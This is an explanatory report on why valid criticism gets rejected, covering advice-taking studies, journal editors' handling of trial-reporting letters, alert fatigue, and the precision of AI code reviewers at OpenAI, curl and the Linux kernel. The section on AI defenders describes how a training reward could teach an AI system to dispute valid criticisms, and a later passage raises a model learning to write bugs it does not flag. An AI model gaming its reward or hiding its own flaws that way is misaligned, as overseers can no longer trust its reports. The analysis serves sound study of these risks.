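Psychologists have a simpler explanation for resistance to criticism. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called it egocentric discounting, the tendency to give other people's opinions too little weight compared with one's own. In a typical experiment, a participant estimates something, such as the distance between two cities, then sees another person's estimate and may revise their own. The weight of advice measures how far they move:

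weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Participants moved an average of 39% of the way from their first estimate towards an adviser's in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, by Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), which combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. For example, someone who first said 100 kilometres and then heard 200 would settle on 139. Moving halfway is best when two people are equally accurate and make independent errors. Participants moved 32% of the way when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies were less likely to be published if participants moved only a little, so the true average may be lower.

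Giving advice a weight of 0.39 loses little accuracy if the adviser is only as good as the participant. Averaging the two estimates equally would halve the expected squared error, and a weight of 0.39 still cuts it by 48%. The loss is larger when the adviser is better. If the adviser's expected squared error is a quarter of the participant's, the best weight is 0.8, which leaves 20% of the participant's original expected squared error, while a weight of 0.48 leaves 33%. A critic who has spent hours comparing a paper with its registry entry is like the better adviser, because they probably know more about that one point than the author remembers.

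Zonca, Giampino and colleagues found the same pattern with artificial advisers (*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, 2026). Their 89 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, stated their confidence, saw an artificial agent's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The seven agents differed in accuracy and in how well their confidence matched it. Participants adjusted to these differences but still relied too heavily on their own judgement, and they lost most when the adviser was good. The bias remained in the second experiment, when the researchers told participants how accurate they and each agent had been, so a lack of information about the adviser can't fully explain it. Embarrassment in front of colleagues can't fully explain it either, since the advisers were programs and the participants earned money for correct answers.

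One possible cause is anchoring, or staying too close to a first estimate. Another, according to *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, is that people know their own reasons but not the adviser's. People might therefore give more weight to an adviser who explains their reasons. Adding advisers may not help much. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) cite evidence that people give others' opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight. If criticism works the same way, an author who hears the same objection from eight readers may be little more inclined to accept it than one who hears it from two.

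The thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that discounting advice may be sensible outside the laboratory, where some advisers are careless or want to mislead. It suggests that participants bring their ordinary caution into experiments where it costs them money. An editor who receives many bad letters could defend discounting them in the same way, but this defence is less convincing when the editor can check the letter against a public record.

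These experiments also differ from criticism because a participant can move 39% of the way towards an adviser's number, while an editor must either publish a correction or not. Someone who becomes somewhat less sure that a paper is sound may still do nothing. A modest bias in weighing advice could therefore lead to many outright rejections, although none of these experiments tested that.

### The fear of admitting an error

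Authors may also believe a criticism is right but refuse to say so because they expect to lose their colleagues' respect. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, tested whether this fear is realistic. They asked 281 published scientists, mostly psychologists, to imagine that another laboratory had twice failed to reproduce a finding and had blogged that it was probably false. Half imagined that the finding was their own, and the rest that it was someone else's. In the scenario, the original scientist then either wrote online that they seemed to have been wrong or said they still thought the effect was real.

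Participants who imagined their own finding gave an average score of 2.87 on a five-point scale where higher scores meant a worse reputation, while those who imagined another scientist's gave 2.24. This is a large effect (partial η² = 0.23, meaning the difference between the groups accounted for 23% of the variation left after allowing for the experiment's other factor). Fetterman and Sassenberg concluded that scientists overestimate the damage.

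The two groups answered different questions, however. Participants who imagined their own finding predicted what "other scientists would" think, while the others reported what "I would" think. People may describe themselves as more forgiving than they are, so the first group's predictions could be closer to the truth. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* cites a survey of people in the United States as evidence that scientists' fears may be well founded. Those respondents were not necessarily scientists, so their opinions may matter less to a researcher's career than colleagues' opinions.

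The results for admitting an error were weaker. Participants judged another scientist slightly less harshly after an admission (2.09) than after a refusal (2.38). The difference was largest for their opinion of the original finding and not significant for the scientist's social reputation. Participants who imagined their own finding expected an admission to make almost no difference (2.85 against 2.90). The effect of admitting differed clearly between the two groups on only one of five measures, suspicion of the scientist's other work, so there is little evidence that participants wrongly expected an admission to hurt them.

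In earlier, unpublished studies of workplace arguments, Fetterman and colleagues had found that people wrongly expected admitting an error to hurt them. The study of scientists mostly failed to replicate that result. Its participants came partly from Twitter, where support for replication may have been unusually strong, and they risked nothing by saying what they would do in an imagined situation. Fetterman and Sassenberg's data therefore give authors some reason to think that admitting an error is safe, but don't establish that authors refuse to do so out of fear.

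The trial authors COMPare criticized had less to admit than the scientists in these scenarios. They could have declared a missing outcome without giving up their main finding, but most didn't. Some may have worried that admitting one slip would make colleagues suspicious of their other research. This is the only point on which Fetterman and Sassenberg found signs that scientists' expectations were wrong.

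### Editors who judge their own decisions

A letter about a misreported trial also criticises the editor who accepted the paper, and that editor's journal decides whether to print the letter. Goldacre and colleagues argue that this is a serious conflict of interest. Medical journals' shared guidelines say authors should respond to substantial criticism, but editors have wide freedom over which letters to publish, as *Letters to the editor on the Zika virus* notes.

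The *Annals* editors not only rejected COMPare's criticism but also warned readers against relying on its assessments. They posted the warning under four of the five COMPare comments on the journal's website, and said they did not think the comment deserved a response. After that, no *Annals* authors discussed whether they had reported their outcomes correctly. The editors later said they had not meant to discourage replies. The disclosures printed with their critique, *Discrepancies between prespecified and reported outcomes* (2016), listed financial interests, including some editors' shares in drug companies, but didn't mention that the editors were defending their own journal's decisions.

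COMPare didn't test whether the conflict caused the rejections. All five journals had it, but the share of letters they published ranged from none to all, so policy and editorial culture must matter too. A proper test would involve sending the same letters to editors who had handled the papers and to editors who hadn't. The COMPare team also had its own connection to the *BMJ*, the journal that responded best, because two team members had worked with it on a transparency campaign.

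Goldacre and colleagues suggest publishing online every letter that meets a basic quality standard. This would stop editors from hiding criticism, but it would not make them issue corrections. The *BMJ* posted both letters it received and corrected only one trial. An outside appeals body could address that, though Goldacre and colleagues knew of no evidence that one would work and worried that interest groups might abuse it.

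### Misunderstanding or unwillingness?

Someone who rejects a correct criticism may not understand the standard, or may understand it and not want to concede. COMPare found three teams that appeared to have only the first problem. They admitted an error but named the wrong one, saying they should have updated the registry to match their paper. That would have made the original plan harder to see. These teams needed a clear explanation of the rule, which publicizing the criticism more widely would not have given them.

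Explaining a criticism doesn't always persuade people to accept it. In a comment under Retraction Watch's interview, an experienced trial researcher objected that Alexander Fleming had not specified the discovery of penicillin in advance. Goldacre explained that COMPare welcomed unexpected findings if authors said they were unexpected. The researcher agreed that trials should present their outcomes clearly, but still accused COMPare of trying to suppress unexpected findings.

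The team that misdescribed its pneumonia outcome had a different problem, because knowing CONSORT better would not have changed what its paper said. Goldacre and colleagues reason that authors who knew they were wrong would risk a false reply only if they expected nobody to expose it. That expectation was reasonable, since journals printed only two of the follow-up letters COMPare wrote to correct mistakes in authors' replies. Goldacre and colleagues also describe "motivated misunderstandings", in which authors don't know the rule well and don't want to learn it, because they only need to survive one round of criticism. Letting the critic answer would help in both cases, and would work best if a judge then had to rule on the disputed point. Without a ruling, readers see two experts contradicting each other and may give up.

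Authors are much more cooperative before publication, when they still need the editor's approval. *Discrepancy review* (2022) supplied two journals with reviewers whose only job was to look for the kind of error COMPare wrote letters about after publication. The reviewers checked 21 manuscripts, and the authors addressed most of their comments. If ignorance were the main obstacle, pointing out an error should work about as well after publication as before. This was a small feasibility study at different journals from the ones COMPare wrote to, so the comparison is only suggestive.

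Authors also resist criticism more when a change would take more work, even before publication. *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing, with limited effect on the final content of accepted manuscripts* reports that authors changed their manuscripts in response to 81.8% of reviewers' comments. They made changes for 96.6% of requests to correct inconsistencies, but for only 51.6% of comments about problems with the methodology and 37.2% of suggestions for other analyses. An author can fix an inconsistency in a minute, but fixing a flawed method may mean repeating the study. Comments about methodology are also more debatable, so some of these refusals were probably justified.

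Giving people the relevant information isn't enough if nobody has to use it. *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process* found that only a third of people who had reviewed a trial for a journal had looked at its registry entry, though most of those who found discrepancies mentioned them. Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End-Points of Randomised Trials*, therefore gave registry information to reviewers at 13 medical journals, in a trial that introduced the change at different times. They found no significant effect on how well published outcomes matched registered ones (estimated difference −6%, 90% confidence interval −27% to 15%). The reviewers in *Discrepancy review* were specifically assigned to compare the two, which may be why their comments led to changes.

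### When the defender is an AI system

Training can give an AI system an incentive to reject valid criticism, much as the fear of losing colleagues' respect does for people, even though the system has no career to protect. Suppose a developer gives the system one point whenever a judge rejects a criticism of its answer, and the judge wrongly rejects 30% of valid criticisms when the system disputes them. Disputing a valid criticism then earns 0.3 points on average, while conceding earns nothing. Training on this reward would favour denial even if the system didn't care about its reputation.

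The developer could also reward concessions, but the size of the reward matters. If the judge rejects 80% of the false alarms that the defender disputes, disputing one earns 0.8 points on average. With a reward of 0.5 for conceding, the defender would do best to concede valid criticisms and dispute false alarms, if it can tell them apart. With a reward of 0.9, it would learn to concede everything. In debate, the judge learns nothing from a system's refusal to concede, because the procedure assigns each system its side.

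An AI defender can misunderstand the standard as easily as a human one. An AI system that doesn't know a change must be declared may sincerely argue that the change was reasonable, as some trial authors did. In both cases, the remedy is to give the defender and the judge the exact rule and the record to compare with it. Replies that change the subject may become more common, because an AI system can write a fluent page about the difficulty of a task with almost no effort. A judge can check whether the reply addresses the specific discrepancy, for instance by naming the page where the outcome reported as missing appears.

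Egocentric discounting and conflicts of interest remain a problem whenever people judge the criticism. A manager who has already formed a view of a supplier may give an AI critic too little weight, as Zonca and colleagues' participants did with artificial advisers. If the manager has already sent the AI's report to the board, upholding the criticism means admitting that they approved a faulty report, so they have the same conflict of interest as the editors who received COMPare's letters.

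## How do false alarms affect the response to true ones?

A judge with no stake in the work may still reject a valid criticism because earlier criticisms from the same source were wrong. Researchers who study alarms call this the cry-wolf effect. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers usually set alarms to go off at the slightest deviation from normal, so that they miss few real dangers. Most of the alarms are then false, so operators come to trust the system less, react more slowly and respond less often.

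Dismissing alarms is sometimes sensible, as it was for Herley's computer users, who clicked past certificate warnings that were nearly always wrong. But an operator may also get into the habit of dismissing alarms without reading them. Better evidence in the alarm would help only operators who still weigh each one.

### Medication alerts in hospitals

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software may warn that the patient is allergic to it or that it interacts with another drug. The doctor can override the alert. Alert fatigue is a decline in doctors' response to a type of alert as they see it repeatedly. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* warns that fatigue with one type may spread to others.

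Doctors often override computerized alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts (92.2%) in 2020.

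A doctor who overrides a warning and keeps the prescription may still accept the warning's advice. The reasons doctors gave most often at the Saudi hospital were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%), though some may have picked a reason just to get past the alert.

In many of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists or doctors checked patients' records to decide whether overrides were appropriate. The share they considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. For allergy alerts, it was at least 63.4% in every study, but for drug interaction alerts it ranged from 0% to 95%. Many overrides were therefore reasonable responses to useless alerts, while others put patients at risk. All five studies that looked at harm from inappropriate overrides reported an increase in adverse drug effects.

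It is harder to show that false alarms caused the bad overrides. At two large American medical centres, the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. Fatigue could explain the rise, but so could a decline in alert quality. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* states that overriding can become automatic, so that clinicians also miss the alerts that could prevent harm.

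If false alarms are the problem, removing unimportant alerts should help. Primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals did this with their drug-interaction alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found that clinicians there accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts over three years, compared with about 8% at the Saudi hospital. Even so, when reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, they judged 31.8% inappropriate.

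The higher acceptance rate doesn't prove that screening reduced fatigue. The hospitals differed in many other ways, and removing bad alerts raises the acceptance rate even if nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose 10 of 100 alerts are important, and doctors accept eight of these and none of the others, an acceptance rate of 8%. If the hospital removes 80 unimportant alerts, doctors who behave as before will accept eight of the remaining 20, or 40%. To tell whether fatigue fell, researchers would need to measure the response to the same important alerts before and after the cut.

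Experiments that vary the number of false alarms in driver warnings have had mixed results. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which more false alarms made drivers comply less, and others in which compliance hardly changed. In its own second experiment, participants ignored the warning sounds whether or not they were fairly reliable. One earlier study found a benefit from false alarms, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system coped better when it missed a hazard.

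### When should a code reviewer comment?

For OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for the expected value of a comment, which the reviewer should try to maximize:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that a valid comment saves a programmer 60 minutes of later repairs, that checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and that a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes on a needless change. If p is the chance that the comment is correct, its value in minutes is:

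60p − 10 − 20(1 − p) = 80p − 30

This is positive only if p is above 30/80, or 37.5%. More generally, the comment must be correct with a probability of at least (checking cost + false-alarm cost) / (cost saved + false-alarm cost). The break-even point moves a long way when the costs change:

| Type of comment | Minutes saved if valid | Minutes to check | Minutes lost to a false alarm | Break-even chance of being correct |
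|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 60 | 10 | 20 | 37.5% |
| Serious security flaw | 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 2.9% |
| Ordinary bug that is hard to verify | 60 | 60 | 20 | 100% |
| Matter of style | 5 | 10 | 20 | None |

Trębacz and colleagues point out that a correct comment about style can take more time to read than the improvement is worth. Comments that are hard to verify are a more serious problem. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz said she had several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong and found only after an hour's investigation that it was right. If every check took that long, a comment on an ordinary bug would at best save as much time as it took to check.

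The break-even point applies to each comment, so a good average is not enough. A reviewer whose comments are right half the time may include some with only a 20% chance of being right, and in the first example each of those loses 14 minutes on average. To leave them out, the reviewer needs a good estimate of how likely each comment is to be right.

The formula also assumes that the programmer judges each comment correctly after checking it. If false alarms have made the programmer so sceptical that they dismiss half of the valid comments, the average saving from a valid comment falls from 60 minutes to 30, and the break-even point rises from 37.5% to 60%. A reviewer that is right half the time would then no longer be worth reading. Any estimate of the time lost to a false alarm should therefore include the time lost when the programmer later dismisses valid comments because of it.

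Developers can sometimes reduce false alarms without missing more bugs. Many earlier AI reviewers saw only the lines that had changed. When Trębacz and colleagues let GPT-5 search the whole codebase and run the code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for code review improved the results further.

At OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 46% for comments on changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and 53% for comments on changes written by people. These figures do not measure precision, because programmers are often judging comments on their own code and may leave a real but minor bug alone or make a needless change in response to a false alarm.

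The gap between 46% and 53% is also hard to interpret, because the reviewer may raise more false alarms about AI-written code, or people may care less about fixing code they didn't write. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code. They keep comparing the two because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it could learn to write bugs that it doesn't flag.

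### Why a checker used in training can be noisier

OpenAI also uses automated checks when it trains models to write code, and accepts many more false alarms from them. Nobody reads these reports one by one, so the formula no longer includes the time people spend checking. A false alarm only gives a sound answer a lower score than it deserves. If that does as much damage as two wasted minutes, and catching a real bug is still worth 60, the break-even point falls to 2/62, or about 3%. The checks can also use information about the task that a deployed reviewer lacks, so they don't have to guess what the programmer wanted.

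This tolerance has limits. Random false alarms largely cancel out over many training examples, but a checker that always objects to the same harmless technique will teach the model to avoid it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy its checker may write overly cautious or stylized code. They therefore treat reviewing in deployment as a separate task with its own training.

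OpenAI built an earlier critic, CriticGPT, for people who rate answers during training. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors then rated AI critiques of the altered code, which was easier because they knew what was wrong. OpenAI used these ratings to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4. It caught many more of the inserted bugs than other contractors did, even though those contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example.

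CriticGPT also invented bugs, and did so more often than people. The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include both the real bug and a false one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest score:

score = predicted quality + bonus × number of passages criticized

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which find more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. The researchers did not know which bonus setting would be best for training, because comparing them properly would have meant collecting separate human ratings for each.

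When contractors started from CriticGPT's draft, they often deleted some of its comments and occasionally added their own. Their critiques were more complete than those of unaided contractors. Compared with CriticGPT's own critiques, theirs were no more complete but contained fewer invented bugs, so the contractors contributed mainly by removing false alarms. They did not remove all of them, and unaided contractors still invented the fewest bugs. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that invented bugs sometimes led the company's raters to make mistakes.

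CriticGPT also examined training answers that a human rater had called "flawless", most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of cases, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered their rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This suggests CriticGPT found flaws people had overlooked, but the comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and a convincing critique may have persuaded some contractors that a sound answer was flawed. In the other 76% of flagged answers, the contractors reported no such problem.

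By December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues considered CriticGPT unsuitable for deployment because it was designed for simpler tasks. It had worked on short pieces of code and couldn't look through the other files of a large program. Trębacz had worked on both CriticGPT and the newer reviewer, which kept some of the earlier methods but added the ability to run code and targets for precision and speed.

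### Security reports to curl

OpenAI can adjust its own reviewer, but the volunteers who maintain free software receive criticism from anyone with an AI model. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet. In 2025, people seeking bug bounties (payments for reporting security flaws) flooded the project with worthless AI-written reports.

Stenberg tried several remedies, according to the Linux news site LWN. He required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Bans did little because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only somewhat. Reporters labelled everything critical, which made the label useless for deciding what to read first. The project ended the bounty at the start of 2026.

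During the same flood, curl's maintainers welcomed a long list of problems that the security researcher Joshua Rogers had found, mostly with an AI code analyser called ZeroPath. Stenberg (2025) recounts in *A new breed of analyzers* that the list contained more than 200 possible problems and led to about 50 fixes. About a quarter of the reports changed the code, a lower share than for OpenAI's reviewer, but Stenberg was impressed. Few of the others were complete false alarms, and many described minor issues that the maintainers disagreed about or didn't think worth fixing.

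Rogers had earned some trust by reporting a real flaw before he sent the list. The examples Stenberg published also identified the faulty lines and explained how the code could fail, so an expert could check them quickly. Stenberg and a colleague got through most of the list in a couple of days. If they had dismissed every AI-assisted report because most were worthless, they would have missed about 50 fixes.

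By April 2026, worthless reports were no longer a problem for curl. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that 15–16% of reports identified a real vulnerability, a share at least as high as before the flood. Ending the bounty had removed one reason to send junk, and AI models had improved, but it is unclear how much each change contributed. A 15% rate would be too low for the ordinary bugs in the table above, but it is easily high enough for security flaws in software this widely used. For this reason, in *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) rejects advice to ignore AI reports, which he says are typically accurate but much too wordy.

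Accurate reports can also exhaust the people who judge them. In spring 2026, curl received reports at about twice the 2025 rate, and it accepted none in July so that Stenberg and the other maintainers could recover. For a time in October, about ten new reports arrived each day, and Stenberg announced in his weekly report of 24 October that the project would handle less severe vulnerabilities in public instead of privately. Higher precision would not have solved this problem, because confirming a valid report and fixing the vulnerability also take time.

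How precise a critic seems depends on what the judge counts as a valid report. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes 45 claimed vulnerabilities that Anthropic's free scanning service sent to curl in one email in November. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs. The last report was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described. The service's precision was therefore 11% for vulnerabilities but 91% for bugs of any kind. Stenberg considered the reports high quality.

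### AI review of the Linux kernel

Linux kernel developers disagree about whether the AI reviewer Sashiko is too noisy. In *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, Gushchin (2026) reported that it found 53% of 1,000 recent bugs that human reviewers had missed. He acknowledged that false alarms were much harder to measure. From reading its reviews, he judged that Sashiko was rarely completely wrong but sometimes raised trivial issues.

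*What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) reports that Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code, wanted to make Sashiko a mandatory part of reviewing that code. He counted 22 cases in which authors replied that their code needed changes and two in which they replied that it didn't. Another 10 to 15 authors had not answered. Stoakes (2026), another memory-management maintainer, objected in an emailed reply that Morton's count treated a whole review as a success if just one of its comments was correct. Stoakes estimated that only about half of the individual comments were valid.

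Both could be right. If a review contains three comments, each with an independent 50% chance of being valid, the chance that at least one is valid is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. That is close to Morton's 22 out of 24, but the author still has to read three comments to find one or two good ones. Stoakes was particularly worried about a rule that authors must answer every comment. New contributors might keep rewriting sound code to satisfy false alarms, and because Sashiko can raise different points each time it runs, a change might never be finished. He proposed that maintainers look only at problems Sashiko rated critical or high, and only if checking them didn't take too long.

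A commenter in the LWN discussion *False positive identification rate* (2026) similarly argued that a convincing false alarm could lead programmers to add a bug, although they usually assume that false alarms only waste time. Another user, Paf, replied that Sashiko was seldom wrong when it was definite and usually phrased its weaker comments as doubts.

In May, two experienced maintainers gave opposite estimates of Sashiko's precision. In *Stop false review statements*, Kozlowski (2026) estimated that roughly 80–90% of its comments were false alarms and said he had stopped reading its reviews. Guenter Roeck replied that 80–90% of the comments he had seen were valid and that he trusted Sashiko significantly more than human reviewers. Neither gave a count. They may have been reviewing different kinds of code, since Gushchin had said at the launch that Sashiko had good instructions for only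 some parts of the kernel. They may also have disagreed about whether a correct but trivial comment is a false alarm. Either way, because Kozlowski has stopped reading the reviews, he will miss any valid comments they contain.

The developers of ext4, a Linux file system, introduced Sashiko more gradually. At first, only the maintainer and the author of a change received its reviews, which limited how many people would lose trust in the tool if it raised too many false alarms. Theodore Ts'o explained, in a message quoted by Pinchart (2026), that the developers then judged the false-alarm rate low enough to send the reviews to everyone on the ext4 mailing list.

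A separate team handles reports of security flaws in the kernel. In the 2026 slides *LLMs and the kernel security process*, Kroah-Hartman wrote that even the "best" models were still wrong a quarter of the time. The team now asks reporters to include a first attempt at a fix, which shifts some of the work back to them. This request may deter fewer people now that AI can also write the fix, and the fix may be worse than the original code, as the curl project found.

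### The cost of a quiet critic

When a critic rarely comments, the flaws it misses do more damage if people take the lack of comments as approval. Research on automation distinguishes responding to an alarm from reliance, which *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines as accepting the absence of an alarm as a true reflection of the world. Reducing a critic's false alarms makes it more reasonable to respond to its comments, but can make it less reasonable to rely on a review that reports no flaws, because the critic may also miss more of them.

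The careful critic in the first section's example flagged 16 of 20 flawed reports and four of 80 sound ones. It therefore passed 80 reports, of which four (5%) were flawed. Suppose a quieter critic flags ten of the flawed reports and only one sound one. Its precision is 91% instead of 80%, but ten of the 89 reports it passes (11%) are flawed. Users will notice that its comments are more often correct, but not that it misses more flaws. They may therefore trust its clean reviews more, even though those reviews are less reliable.

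Studies of other automated systems suggest that complacency is a danger. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that people are more likely to monitor a system too little when it is highly reliable. In one study, participants caught more of the automation's failures when it was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task manually. Adding false alarms would therefore be a poor way to keep people alert.

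Kozlowski originally complained about clean reviews, after Sashiko added a "Reviewed-by" tag to a change. Under the kernel's rules, a reviewer who gives this tag is stating an opinion that no serious problems remain. Kozlowski argued that a program can't give the tag because it can't hold an opinion. A more practical objection is that Sashiko had missed 47% of the bugs in Gushchin's test. Roeck replied that human reviewers can't guarantee that code is free of bugs either, and that Sashiko had found many bugs in changes that people had already tagged.

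Trębacz said people at OpenAI had already begun to rely on the code reviewer as verification, and risked taking its approval to mean code was safe to deploy. The company has seen fewer changes that later needed a bug fix, which suggests the reviewer has so far prevented more bugs than this reliance has let through. But later fixes reveal only the bugs somebody has found, and programmers who trust a clean review have less reason to look for the rest.

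## Which comments from AI reviewers do people act on?

OpenAI's programmers changed their code after about half of its AI reviewer's comments. Studies of other AI reviewers report rates from 1% to 74%, partly because they count different things. Most of these studies use data from GitHub, a website where programmers propose changes to a program and other people comment on particular lines. If a maintainer is satisfied, they merge the change into the program. Once people have finished with a comment, they can mark it as resolved. GitHub lets projects block merging until every comment is resolved, so people may sometimes mark comments as resolved just to get their change merged.

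*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments that three AI tools made in 341 popular Python projects. It counted a comment as resolved if somebody had marked it resolved.

| Tool | Share resolved | Resolved comments | All comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 72.9% | 33,265 | 45,668 |
| Cursor | 67.2% | 4,554 | 6,778 |
| Codex | 54.8% | 1,242 | 2,267 |

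The tools comment on different things, so these rates don't show which tool is most accurate. About 88% of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex were about code that did the wrong thing or lacked a function, compared with 18% of Copilot's. Copilot commented more on documentation and alternative ways to write the code. Across all three tools, developers acted on about 74% of comments about making code easier to read and maintain and 67% of comments about faults in how it works. This seven-point difference is too small to explain the 18-point gap between Copilot and Codex. The tools also worked in different projects, whose developers may have different habits about closing comments.

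### Most dismissals are silent

Of the 15,652 unresolved comments, 1,056 (7%) received a reply. For the rest, nobody recorded whether the developer disagreed with the comment, forgot about it or never read it, so toolmakers can't tell from most unresolved comments whether to reduce false alarms or explain valid criticisms better.

Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions in which the author of the change had replied to an unresolved comment. They sorted the replies as follows:

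| Reply | Discussions |
|---|---|
| Accepted the comment | 114 |
| The code is like this on purpose | 112 |
| The comment is incorrect | 67 |
| Disagreed or asked for proof | 39 |
| Needs more discussion | 36 |
| Passed the work to a colleague or an AI agent | 31 |
| Postponed the change | 25 |
| The drawback is acceptable | 19 |
| The code already deals with the problem | 12 |
| The comment isn't worth acting on | 11 |
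| Unclear | 4 |

In 114 of these discussions (24%), the developer had accepted the comment, often writing "Fixed" or "Done" without marking it as resolved. If developers had accepted the same share of all unresolved comments, the overall rate would rise from 71% to 78%. The true rate is probably below 78%, because someone who has fixed a problem has more reason to reply than someone who has ignored it.

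The most common reason for rejecting a comment was that the code was intentional. In one case, the AI suggested that the program handle a missing value, and the developer replied that the team had discussed this and preferred an error. The AI may have described the code correctly but lacked information about the team's preference. Experienced contributors gave 81 of the 112 replies of this kind, or 72%. They gave this reason in 81 of 284 discussions, or 29%. The paper's summary mistakenly uses the first percentage when it says that they rejected over 72% of comments for this reason.

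Incorrect comments came next, such as one AI tool's warning that a change had removed setup steps that had never existed. Some of the 67 "incorrect" comments may have been valid, because the categories record what developers wrote, and developers can be wrong, as Trębacz was about some comments on her own code.

### Why the reported rates differ so much

In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) checked whether comments had been addressed in the code instead of relying on the resolve button. They found 22,326 comments by AI review tools in 178 projects and kept the 4,486 that were in English and on changes that were later merged. They also collected 1,166 human comments from the same projects and periods for comparison. One language model judged whether each comment contained a specific suggestion, and another judged whether later changes to the file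 had addressed it. On 150 comments that people had also labelled, this method correctly judged whether the comment had been addressed about 91% of the time.

Developers addressed 60% of the human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of the AI comments, depending on the tool. This is partly because many AI comments contained no specific suggestion. The most widely used tool, ChatGPT-CodeReview, sent the model a short, general prompt, and 40% of its comments contained no suggestion or only a vague one. But the gap was even larger among comments with specific suggestions. Developers addressed about 79% of those from people and 9% of those from AI.

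These tools were also much weaker than current ones. Most used models from the GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 families. Developers addressed 5.5% of ChatGPT-CodeReview's specific suggestions when it ran on GPT-3.5 and 16.4% when it ran on GPT-4.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied newer tools in 300 projects and found that developers still adopted only 16.6% of 88,011 AI suggestions, compared with 56.5% of 25,673 human ones. The study covered only comments that included replacement code a developer could apply directly. A suggestion counted as adopted only if it brought the line closer to the proposed code and the change survived until the maintainers merged it.

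Cynthia and colleagues counted 75.5% of the AI comments with this kind of replacement code as useful, meaning a person had resolved the comment or said they had dealt with it. The two studies covered different projects and tools, but much of the difference between 75.5% and 16.6% probably comes from the definitions. Zhong and colleagues' definition misses some criticisms that developers agreed with. In a sample of 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had drawn a response, developers had fixed the problem another way in 24.0% of cases. In a further 11.2%, they said they had fixed it, but the researchers found no matching change. The most common reason for not adopting a suggestion was that the proposed code was wrong (28.7%), but wrong code can come with a valid criticism.

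*Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that developers at one company accepted 73.8% of a tool's comments, although changes took longer to close on average after the company introduced it. Google estimated an acceptance rate of about 40% for its AutoCommenter tool by checking whether the tool would still make the same comment after the code had changed, but *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) acknowledges that an unrelated edit could also make a comment disappear.

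| Study | What counts as success | AI comments | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Automated Code Review In Practice* | Developers accepted and implemented the comment | 73.8% | – |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Somebody marked the comment as resolved | 54.8–72.9% | – |
| *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* | The tool would no longer make the comment | about 40% | – |
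| Zhong and colleagues | The merged code was closer to the proposed code | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Sun and colleagues | Later changes addressed a specific suggestion | 0.9–19.2% | 60.0% |

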